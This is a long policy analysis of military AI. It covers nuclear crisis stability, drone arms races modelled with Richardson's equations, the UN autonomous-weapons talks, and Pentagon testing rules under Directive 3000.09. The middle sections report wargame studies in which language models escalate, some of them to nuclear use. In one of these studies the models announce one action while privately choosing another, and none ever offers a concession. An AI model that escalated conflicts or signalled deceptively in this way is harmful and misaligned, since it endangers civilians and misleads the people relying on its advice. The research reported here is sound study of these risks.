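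The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that even AGI would not make a disarming strike reliable. Nobody could rehearse it realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. His argument should apply even more strongly to existing AI. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is about to become capable of a disarming strike may still attack first.

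A state that fears for its nuclear force may also automate part of it. RAND describes Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to reach the American coast after an American first strike. Communication under water is so difficult that the drone would have to evade defences by itself.

AI might give leaders more time to decide if militaries use it for early warning. Suppose a missile will land in 30 minutes, and it takes 12 minutes to confirm the attack and 8 to carry out an order to retaliate. Leaders have 10 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the attack in 7 minutes would give them 15. But Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that the software could also report an attack that isn't happening.

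A false alarm nearly led to disaster without AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. Petrov told his superiors it was a malfunction, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

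Scharre says an automated system would have followed its programming. His interviewer objected that a language model might have learned enough about nuclear strategy to question the warning as Petrov did. That is possible, but a model trained on accounts of Petrov could also dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* treats what an AI would have done as unknown.

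### What does the Biden–Xi statement cover?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political commitment is not backed by a treaty, and there is no way to check that either side keeps it.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) still counted both countries among the seven nuclear-armed states (all but Israel and North Korea) that have said in some form that humans will stay in control. The pledge is still on the record, but the count doesn't show that Biden's successor has reaffirmed it or that the two militaries have turned it into procedures.

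The pledge usefully rules out the most extreme form of automation, but it applies only to the final decision. AI could still produce the warning, rank the options and estimate how much time is left. The pledge also doesn't restrict conventional weapons or surveillance software that threaten the other side's nuclear forces.

### A mistake taken for an order

A crisis can also escalate slowly, with people making every decision after the first. Suppose an American autonomous weapon misfires near Taiwan and kills Chinese sailors. The US government says it was an accident, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack, and China's leaders cannot inspect the software to check. If they wrongly believe the explanation, they look weak and invite another attack, but if they wrongly reject it and retaliate, they have started a fight over a software fault.

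States misread each other even without AI. In a war simulation for the US Department of Defense (2014), the Chinese side moved nuclear missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. The American side took this as a show of resolve and sent missile submarines to sea. The Chinese side then moved its own submarines to show resolve, but American intelligence never noticed. AI could improve surveillance and help detect such submarine movements, but it is less likely to explain why the missiles moved.

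Military AI may be especially likely to miss signals of restraint. A commander who pulls drones back to calm a crisis needs the enemy to understand why, but the enemy's software may record only that the drones have moved. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those meant to de-escalate.

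### What happened in the games?

The RAND study included a wargame, an exercise in which people act out a conflict to see what decisions they make. The speed of the autonomous systems in the game led to inadvertent escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, so real leaders might deliberately loosen control as a threat. The study, which RAND describes as exploratory, shows that experts can imagine and act out such an escalation, but it doesn't measure how likely that is.

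Later studies used language models as players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Companies have since replaced the models in the study.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and three versions of ChatGPT handled a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia boats surround an American carrier group near Taiwan. The experts, in 48 teams, first set rules for a new AI weapon. Then, whatever they had recommended, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams had to plan a response. The ChatGPT versions played the same game, with 80 simulations for each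 setup.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer GPT-4 matched them on only 10, and GPT-4o on only 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick out targets. Whether the simulated players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

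The human results are also troubling. The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it wasn't, and varied how well its crew was trained. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, though with only 48 teams, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time. Each announced an intended action and privately chose its real one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are for battlefield targets, and in 76% at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

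Payne's games also included accidents. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent saw only the result. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme before an accident escalated its choice to all-out war.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. A deadline in his games meant that a losing position was about to become final, not that the model had less time to think. It therefore resembles a closing window for attack more than a leader having only ten minutes to decide.

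### Why are the nuclear figures so different?

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios, with different countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Actual use was rare. Gemini chose it most often, 1.9% of the time.

Payne's 95% can be reconciled with this because it is a share of games, not of decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If each choice independently had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one. With a 10% chance, 96% would. Choices in a game aren't independent, since one attack provokes another, but long games will still produce rare choices that a single question mostly misses.

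The rules of a game may explain still more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, both played by AI. The players found a peaceful way out, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version ran only a few times. The players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, but League and Dawson say they do not know which difference from Payne's setup mattered.

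They report that other analysts, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, blame the training text, which contains plenty of Cold War writing about nuclear threats and much less about calming a crisis. Both explanations could be partly right. Running the same model through the same scenario a few hundred times could test League and Dawson's explanation.

### What can a chatbot show about a state?

A simulation with a language model is good evidence about the advice that model might give, but poor evidence about what a government would do. A president has to persuade officials, may be afraid, and answers to people who could die, while a model playing a president has a written goal and perhaps a list of thirty moves. A nuclear ending also does not by itself show that AI is more dangerous than people. The American wargame Proud Prophet, which had human players, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in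 1983, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025).

Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check a model's choices at the highest levels of escalation against real ones.

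Models also give inconsistent advice about escalation. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, shuffling the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. An officer who asks once can't know whether asking again would produce the opposite recommendation. A military that plans to use a model for crisis planning should therefore test that exact model many times, with its real instructions.

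### Reasons to expect restraint

Sceptics doubt that commanders would give up enough control for this to happen. Senior officers tend to guard their authority, as American naval captains did when radio arrived, and Scharre finds a strong belief in the US military that humans should stay in the loop. But he also expects competition to push militaries to remove people from some decisions, because an enemy with worse but faster systems could still win. Leaders may also see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because a human might back down.

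The sceptics have better evidence on drones. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found the same tendency in crisis games, where players retaliated less when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft. The Forge, an Australian military website, contrasts his findings with a report in which the research organisation CNA expected automated systems to be escalatory. CNA's argument was largely conceptual, so Lin-Greenberg's evidence deserves more weight.

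It covers only one kind of incident, though. A government can overlook the loss of its own drone because nobody died, but it would find it harder to overlook another country's drone killing its sailors. Commanders may also send drones where they would not risk a crew, and so cause more incidents even if each is less dangerous.

Better information can also calm a crisis. Software that showed a suspected mobilisation to be a routine exercise, or a reported launch to be sunlight on clouds, would remove a reason to attack. But the same satellites and algorithms that show a government it is not under attack could also help it find a rival's hidden missiles. Whether they calm a crisis therefore depends partly on what the rival thinks the surveillance is for.

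## Does fielding military AI start an arms race in autonomous weapons?

Several governments are buying far more drones than before, and the Pentagon has asked for an enormous increase in funding. Russia and Ukraine have clearly each built more drones during their war as the other did. It is too early to say the same of the United States and China, because most of the American money has only been requested and China publishes little about its spending. A United Nations conference that could have started negotiations on a treaty to limit autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue discussions.

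### What would count as an arms race?

In an arms race, each side spends more or builds more weapons because its rival does. Two countries that both buy drones after watching the war in Ukraine may have drawn the same lesson from the war rather than reacted to each other. To tell the difference, we would need to know whether either country would have bought fewer drones if the other had bought fewer.

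Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, turned this idea into a model. Each year, a country adds weapons in proportion to its rival's stock and sheds them in proportion to its own, because weapons are expensive to keep. It also adds a constant amount for reasons unrelated to the rival's stock, such as ambition or old grievances. If the country has *x* weapons and its rival has *y*, then:

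change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *k* is the reaction rate, *a* is the cost rate and *g* is the constant push. The rival's equation has the same form. If the two sides are identical and *a* is larger than *k*, their stocks stop changing when each has *g* ÷ (*a* − *k*) weapons. The table uses a cost rate of 0.5 and a constant push of 10, and both sides start with no weapons.

| Reaction rate | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Settles at |
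|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 29 | 80 | 128 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 159 | 573 | Never |

In the first row, neither side reacts to the other, yet both build up to 20, so growth alone doesn't prove there is a race. Raising the reaction rate from 0.3 to 0.45 quadruples the level at which stocks settle. At 0.6, the reaction to the rival outweighs the cost of keeping weapons, and the build-up never ends.

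After three years, though, the race that never settles has produced only about a third more weapons than the one that settles at 50. The current surge in military drones began not much more than three years ago, so even good data might not show whether this race will settle.

Richardson found that his model fitted European military spending just before the First World War quite well. But he said it showed what people would do if they did not stop to think, and governments can change course. The model also treats all weapons as equally threatening, which matters for drones because some drone-related spending goes to shooting them down.

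### Do the spending figures show a race?

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 looks like the start of a race. It includes $53.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, more than 200 times the group's budget the year before. According to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026), the group's share alone is larger than the defence budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the total request for drones and defences against them at $75 billion.

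The 200-fold increase is misleading, however. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance. Some of this money would therefore have appeared elsewhere in earlier budgets. The $4.5 billion for autonomy is only 0.3% of the total military request of $1.5 trillion.

The whole military request is 42% larger than the previous year's budget. Even if all $53.6 billion were new money, it would make up only about an eighth of the increase. Congress has not agreed to most of it, and the Senate committee proposed far less. Hegseth's request for about $50 billion shouldn't be added to the $53.6 billion, because MeriTalk places the $53.6 billion in the same reconciliation package that Hegseth was talking about. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026), however, treats the two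 as separate.

China's figures are much smaller and much less complete. The public AI contracts that the CSET researchers found totalled about $268 million a year and were growing. That total could reflect a modest Chinese programme or only the visible part of a large one. American planners have to guess which, and they may react as much to their fears about China's capabilities as to its actual purchases.

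The Senate Appropriations Committee says its spending reflects the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", including China and Russia. It also complains that American training and doctrine have been slow to take in lessons from modern battlefields. In Richardson's terms, the threat from rivals belongs to the reaction rate, while the complaint about training and doctrine is closer to the constant push. Nobody has separated the two in the American figures, and a single year's request is not enough data to do it.

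European governments are more plainly responding to a rival, Russia, though also to what drones have done in Ukraine. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. That October, Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, announced that Germany would spend €10 billion on drones over several years, though that figure includes remotely piloted drones.

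Russia and Ukraine come closest to Richardson's model. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised that Ukraine would build a million drones the next year. In September 2024 President Putin said Russia's output would rise that year from about 140,000 to 1.4 million. Ukraine built about twice as many as Zelensky had promised, and planned to buy around 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. But these countries are at war and lose drones every day, so much of the production replaces losses, and most of the drones are not autonomous.

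An arms race in drones could turn into one in autonomous weapons with little new hardware, since autonomous software can often run on the same airframes. October guidance from the acting US Army secretary already goes beyond small drones, calling for faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review. The guidance also creates a new command and expands careers in robotics. Officers whose careers depend on these weapons will have a reason to ask for more of them regardless of what China does.

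### Can safety suffer without a race in spending?

Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit the usual definition of an arms race, which requires unusually fast growth in arms. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon was spending about $5 billion a year on AI research, less than 1% of its budget. He contrasted this with the naval race before the First World War, when British and German spending on warships surged.

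The 2026 request weakens that argument but doesn't overturn it. It includes $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, which is about the same as Scharre's figure, although the categories differ. It also includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. If Congress approved the full request, AI's share of the Pentagon's budget would be several times what it was in 2021. At the level the Senate committee proposed, AI spending would still be growing quickly, but it would hardly dominate the budget.

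Scharre's main worry was that militaries would compete on speed, both to field systems sooner and to act faster in battle. If a weapon needs a year of testing but a rival seems likely to finish its own version in six months, a commander may prefer to field the weapon after six months too, even if both countries would be safer with a full year of tests. This can happen without either country spending more, and both may end up with less reliable weapons and no lead.

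There are already signs of this pressure in Washington. At an Army conference in October, Hegseth told a panel, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away," according to Military Times. He was talking about removing bureaucracy, and the delays that sank Replicator suggest that some of those rules probably should go. But testing requirements also slow fielding, and the Pentagon had already set up a board that can waive some of them.

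Armed forces have a selfish reason to resist pressure to cut testing. A weapon that fails in combat endangers the side that fielded it, and officers remember friendly-fire incidents. This incentive protects best against faults that show up in normal use. The Patriot missile system was in service for years before its faults became clear in Iraq, where it operated among many friendly aircraft. A military can therefore want reliable weapons and still not discover that it has cut too much testing.

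### Do autonomous weapons make war cheaper to start?

Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons could make wars more common. Leaders who send soldiers abroad have to answer to families and voters when those soldiers die. If machines replace many of the soldiers, an attacker loses fewer people, which weakens one of the main political restraints on starting a war. The paper focuses mostly on small wars that a government might not otherwise fight, and on the chance that one of them grows into a larger war.

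The usual reply is that defenders can buy the same weapons. Suppose a government values a piece of territory at 100, has a 60% chance of taking it, and expects a war to bring losses worth 80. It does not attack, because the expected gain is only 60. Autonomous weapons then cut the expected losses to 50, and attacking becomes worthwhile. But if the defender's drones also reduce the chance of success to 40%, the expected gain falls to 40 and the government is again better off not attacking.

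American plans for Taiwan rely on this reasoning. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, as commander of US forces in the Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an unmanned "hellscape" that would delay a Chinese invasion. Cheap drones may favour the defender there because an invasion fleet has to cross open water in large, visible ships. But drones could also help an attacker blockade the island or wear down its air defences without landing troops.

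The reply is much weaker if the target has few drones and no powerful ally. A large state could then fight with little risk to its soldiers, and the weaker side could do little to inflict losses in return. The American campaign against Iran is an ambiguous example. It put fewer American troops at risk than the invasion of Iraq did because there was no ground invasion. But crewed aircraft and conventional missiles had made that possible without autonomous weapons, and the war was still expensive. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are probably right that autonomy removes one restraint on war, but how much that matters depends on how many other restraints the attacker faces.

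### Who else can get them?

Autonomous weapons can come from smaller powers. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya's civil war had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and described it as programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer said an operator selects the targets. But if the panel was right about the programming, a faction in a civil war had acquired an autonomous weapon from a middle-sized producer.

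*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, August 2026) called autonomous weapons "already a reality" and blamed an arms race for speeding up their development and use. Yet at a press conference that month, the ICRC and the UN could not confirm that anyone had ever used a weapon that targets people without human intervention (Burkhalter, *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, 2026). The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first includes systems like the Phalanx. Confirming that a weapon attacked people without human intervention is much harder, because investigators would need to know what the operator did.

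Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them, according to Anews. Ukraine's guidance modules show that the hardware is cheap enough for such groups to buy.

An armed group would have trouble matching an army's recognition software, which needs constant retraining on fresh footage. But a group that doesn't mind killing civilians can manage with software that recognises people and little else. Horowitz's prediction that cheap AI would spread quickly therefore looks most convincing for the crudest weapons, which are also the least likely to comply with the law. A treaty between states would not bind these groups directly, though it might reduce the supply of components and give police a reason to seize them.

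### What did the experts agree in September?

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026.

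The report defines the weapons, says that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply with international humanitarian law. It also covers ways to reduce risk and hold people accountable. The group's Dutch chairman called this a "monumental result". Human Rights Watch (2026) called it "significantly watered down" and blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

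According to Human Rights Watch, the final version narrowed the legal basis from international law in general to international humanitarian law, and dropped references to:

- the design and development of the weapons
- ethical considerations
- predictability and reliability
- explainability and traceability, which would help investigators work out how a system chose its target

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, adds that the two countries removed a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Their diplomats spent almost 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The requirement would have made it harder for a commander to skip the review to save time, though it would not have guaranteed that anyone caught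 a mistake like the one at Minab.

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting a few days later. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records its delegate as saying that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. He also claimed that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Austria's delegate replied that another mandate to discuss the subject would solve nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate.

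### Who blocked a treaty in November?

Support for negotiations had been growing quickly. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom counted more than 40 states in favour at the start of a session in March 2026 and more than 70 by its end. By September, 76 states were in favour, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument.

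The conference that could act on this meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations, and campaigners wanted a treaty within a year. Members instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument by consensus. The experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028. The conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

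Russia did the most to prevent a stronger result. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report, says that Russia stalled from the first day and that diplomats accused it of acting in bad faith. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The same diplomats said the American delegates had looked for a compromise. But the United States and Israel still opposed a binding treaty, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

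The positions of some other countries are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also reports that European and NATO states supported or were open to a new protocol, without explaining how both can be true. China was also open to a protocol, but it risks little by taking that position while Russia and the United States are blocking one, so a Chinese vote for specific limits would be better evidence of restraint.

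UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The previous five-yearly conference also failed to start negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2021), so there is little reason to expect consensus in 2028 unless Russia or the United States changes its position.

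Supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, perhaps through the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. States banned cluster munitions in 2008 by negotiating outside the convention. But the United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined that ban, and all three have supplied or used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage smaller states from buying them and make sales harder, but it would do little to slow competition between the countries that stayed out.

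### Why would a treaty be hard to check?

Governments that wanted limits would have trouble confirming that their rivals kept to them. Under the New START nuclear treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit missile bases and count warheads. Counting drones would reveal little about their autonomy, because a drone that waits for a person to approve its target may look identical to one that doesn't. Inspecting the software would help, but few armies would show it to an enemy that might search it for weaknesses, and an army that did could load a different version after the inspectors left.

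This uncertainty could itself drive a race. A government that can't tell whether its rival's drones need human approval may assume they don't and give its own drones more autonomy. In Richardson's model, where each side arms in response to the other's stock of weapons, this government would be responding to a stock it had only assumed.

A treaty could restrict things that are easier to see, such as a drone's size, the weight of its warhead or the number a country owns. Those limits would also restrict ordinary remote-controlled drones, so armies that depend on drones would find the limits unattractive. A ban on weapons that target people would be narrower, but the difference between recognising a tank and recognising a person is again mostly in the software.

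Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested another approach in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A state would keep a record of each attack, including evidence that a person had controlled it, and promptly give an international body a digital fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the attack. If someone later accused the state of breaking the treaty, it could produce the record, and the body could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it.

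Such a system could clear a state that kept honest records, but it would not catch attacks that a state never recorded, or show in peacetime what a state's weapons can do. It would also require traceability, which the September text no longer mentions.

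## Can rules on responsible use keep fast fielding safe?

With no treaty likely soon, the limits on American military AI come mostly from rules the Pentagon writes for itself. Directive 3000.09 sets a demanding standard for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's leaders can waive or rewrite the directive, and it doesn't cover the targeting software that American commanders use most. Suppliers' contract terms and promises between governments have been even weaker.

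### One weapon's path through the directive

Suppose a company offers the Pentagon the forest drone from the earlier example, which attacks any missile launcher it finds in a set area. It is an autonomous weapon, so it needs a senior review unless it fits one of four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks
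- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous craft
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only to weapons that attack equipment, not people. A gun like the Phalanx fits the second exemption. The forest drone goes looking for targets, so it fits none of the exemptions and needs approval twice. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The head of acquisition replaces the head of research for the second approval, before fielding.

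The reviewers have to decide whether the drone allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense directive never defines that phrase, but it does list things to check. The drone must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its design must account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Its controls must show what the drone will do by itself and how to switch it off.

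A commander who knows how often the drone mistakes lorries for launchers would probably meet this standard by sending it over a forest without civilians for twenty minutes, but probably not by sending it over a town for a day. Most real missions fall between these two, and the directive leaves those to the reviewers.

Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision turned a vague process from 2012 into a procedure that officials could follow, without adding major new limits. It is hard to know how strict the reviewers are. No weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had.

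### How much testing is enough?

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for behaviour the designers did not expect. The developers must also show that they can reprogram the drone quickly to correct a fault. After software changes, testers must check that the safety features still work.

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no pass mark. It also says that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless. But reviewers must then decide how many wrong attacks are acceptable, and showing that the rate is low takes a great many trials.

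If the drone attacks the wrong thing in a share *p* of its missions, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5%. So 300 trials without a wrong attack give roughly 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%.

| Trials without a wrong attack | Error rate ruled out (95% confidence) | Wrong attacks in 5,000 missions at that rate |
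|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 500 |
| 300 | about 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 5 |

The trials also have to resemble the war the drone will fight in. Simulations make it affordable to run many trials, and the directive encourages them, but a simulated forest contains only the sources of confusion its designers thought to include. If the developers then replace the recognition software every month, the earlier trials become less and less useful for predicting how the drone that soldiers are using will behave.

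### Waivers and a smaller testing office

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if one of the officials responsible for it asks. The directive's testing rules and the law of war still apply. But senior officials use the review to check that the testing took place, so waiving it makes the testing rules easier to neglect.

The Pentagon's AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board with broader power. Kane and Chaudhry write that the board can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. That presumably includes the directive's testing rules, since the directive is policy and not a statute, though there seems to be no public record of the board waiving them.

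The strategy's reasoning is that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", which usually means AI failing to act as people intend. That is probably right for software that drafts routine letters. But imperfect alignment could lead the forest drone to attack a school bus, and a general preference for speed is a poor guide to how much testing the drone needs.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to do the checking. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses weapons under realistic conditions, to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said some of its work was redundant, and he expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year. The armed services run most tests themselves, so testing continues. But the directive makes this office responsible for setting standards for realistic tests and judging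 whether the weapons it oversees have met them.

The planned command for autonomous warfare may test its own weapons. A Senate committee's version of the command would have its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That could shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it. But the mission statement that Vincent quotes from the Pentagon's November memo is about building quickly, at scale and at low cost, and doesn't mention testing. A commander whose success depends on delivering drones has a reason to test them less rigorously.

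### Why does Maven need no senior review?

Maven isn't a weapon, so it could recommend a thousand targets in a day without the review the forest drone would need. Suppose an officer accepts a launcher from Maven's list after a five-second glance, and a crew sends a guided drone to hit it. That drone is also exempt because it is semi-autonomous. AI has then found the target and guided the weapon without triggering a senior review. This gap is serious because people often follow advice they cannot check.

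The targeting doctrine of April 2026 partly addresses responsible use. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use, warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and gives more attention to protecting civilians. But it also anticipates AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, and says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but doesn't provide them.

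A warning to be careful is hard to enforce because investigators can't easily find out whether an officer was cautious enough. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that each target be checked automatically against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any discrepancy. If the Pentagon required this check for every target, investigators could find out afterwards whether anyone had run it.

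### What did the June memorandum change?

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, so its 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September. The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. News coverage up to early December does not seem to mention a published update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an unpublished update, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can judge.

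The memorandum gives little idea of what the update will contain. It calls for AI to be adopted faster, but also to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Kane and Chaudhry complain that it names no office responsible for ensuring this and provides no money. That is slightly unfair, because the memorandum orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to draft standard testing methods within 120 days, and plans a test range for AI if funds are available. But it doesn't say who must refuse a system that has not passed testing.

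Kane and Chaudhry also say that the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month. The published text calls only for "rapid onboarding", and the 30-day rule comes from the January strategy. The memorandum states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so the Pentagon's own officials have to enforce its safety requirements.

### Does testing slow adoption or speed it up?

Soldiers on a base under drone attack can be killed while they wait for permission to use equipment that would protect them. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September on drone defences in which Hegseth addressed this problem. Under the memo, officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and use test results from other services. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information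 they need. Officials are also to issue interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.

Much of this looks sensible. If the Navy has already tested a jammer, the Army learns little by repeating the same test. But an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, while the memo doesn't seem to require the same of an official who approves one. This gives an official who is unsure a reason to approve.

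Kane and Chaudhry, on the other hand, argue that soldiers avoid systems they don't trust. They think the problem is worse for generative models, which perform many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before deployment is not enough. As evidence, they cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which models made up answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models, and a military system that looks up its facts in a database may do much better. But such a wide range suggests that buyers cannot assume a model is reliable.

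There is some evidence that testing earns trust, such as the warship captain who put off an AI update and the West Point cadets who listened more to a well-tested adviser. Neither case shows that thorough testing gets a system into routine use sooner. The two arguments are also about different delays. Trials may reveal a fault, unlike time spent waiting for a signature. The Pentagon could cut most of the waiting and keep the trials, but a board that can waive testing requirements is free to cut the trials too.

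### Can a supplier set limits?

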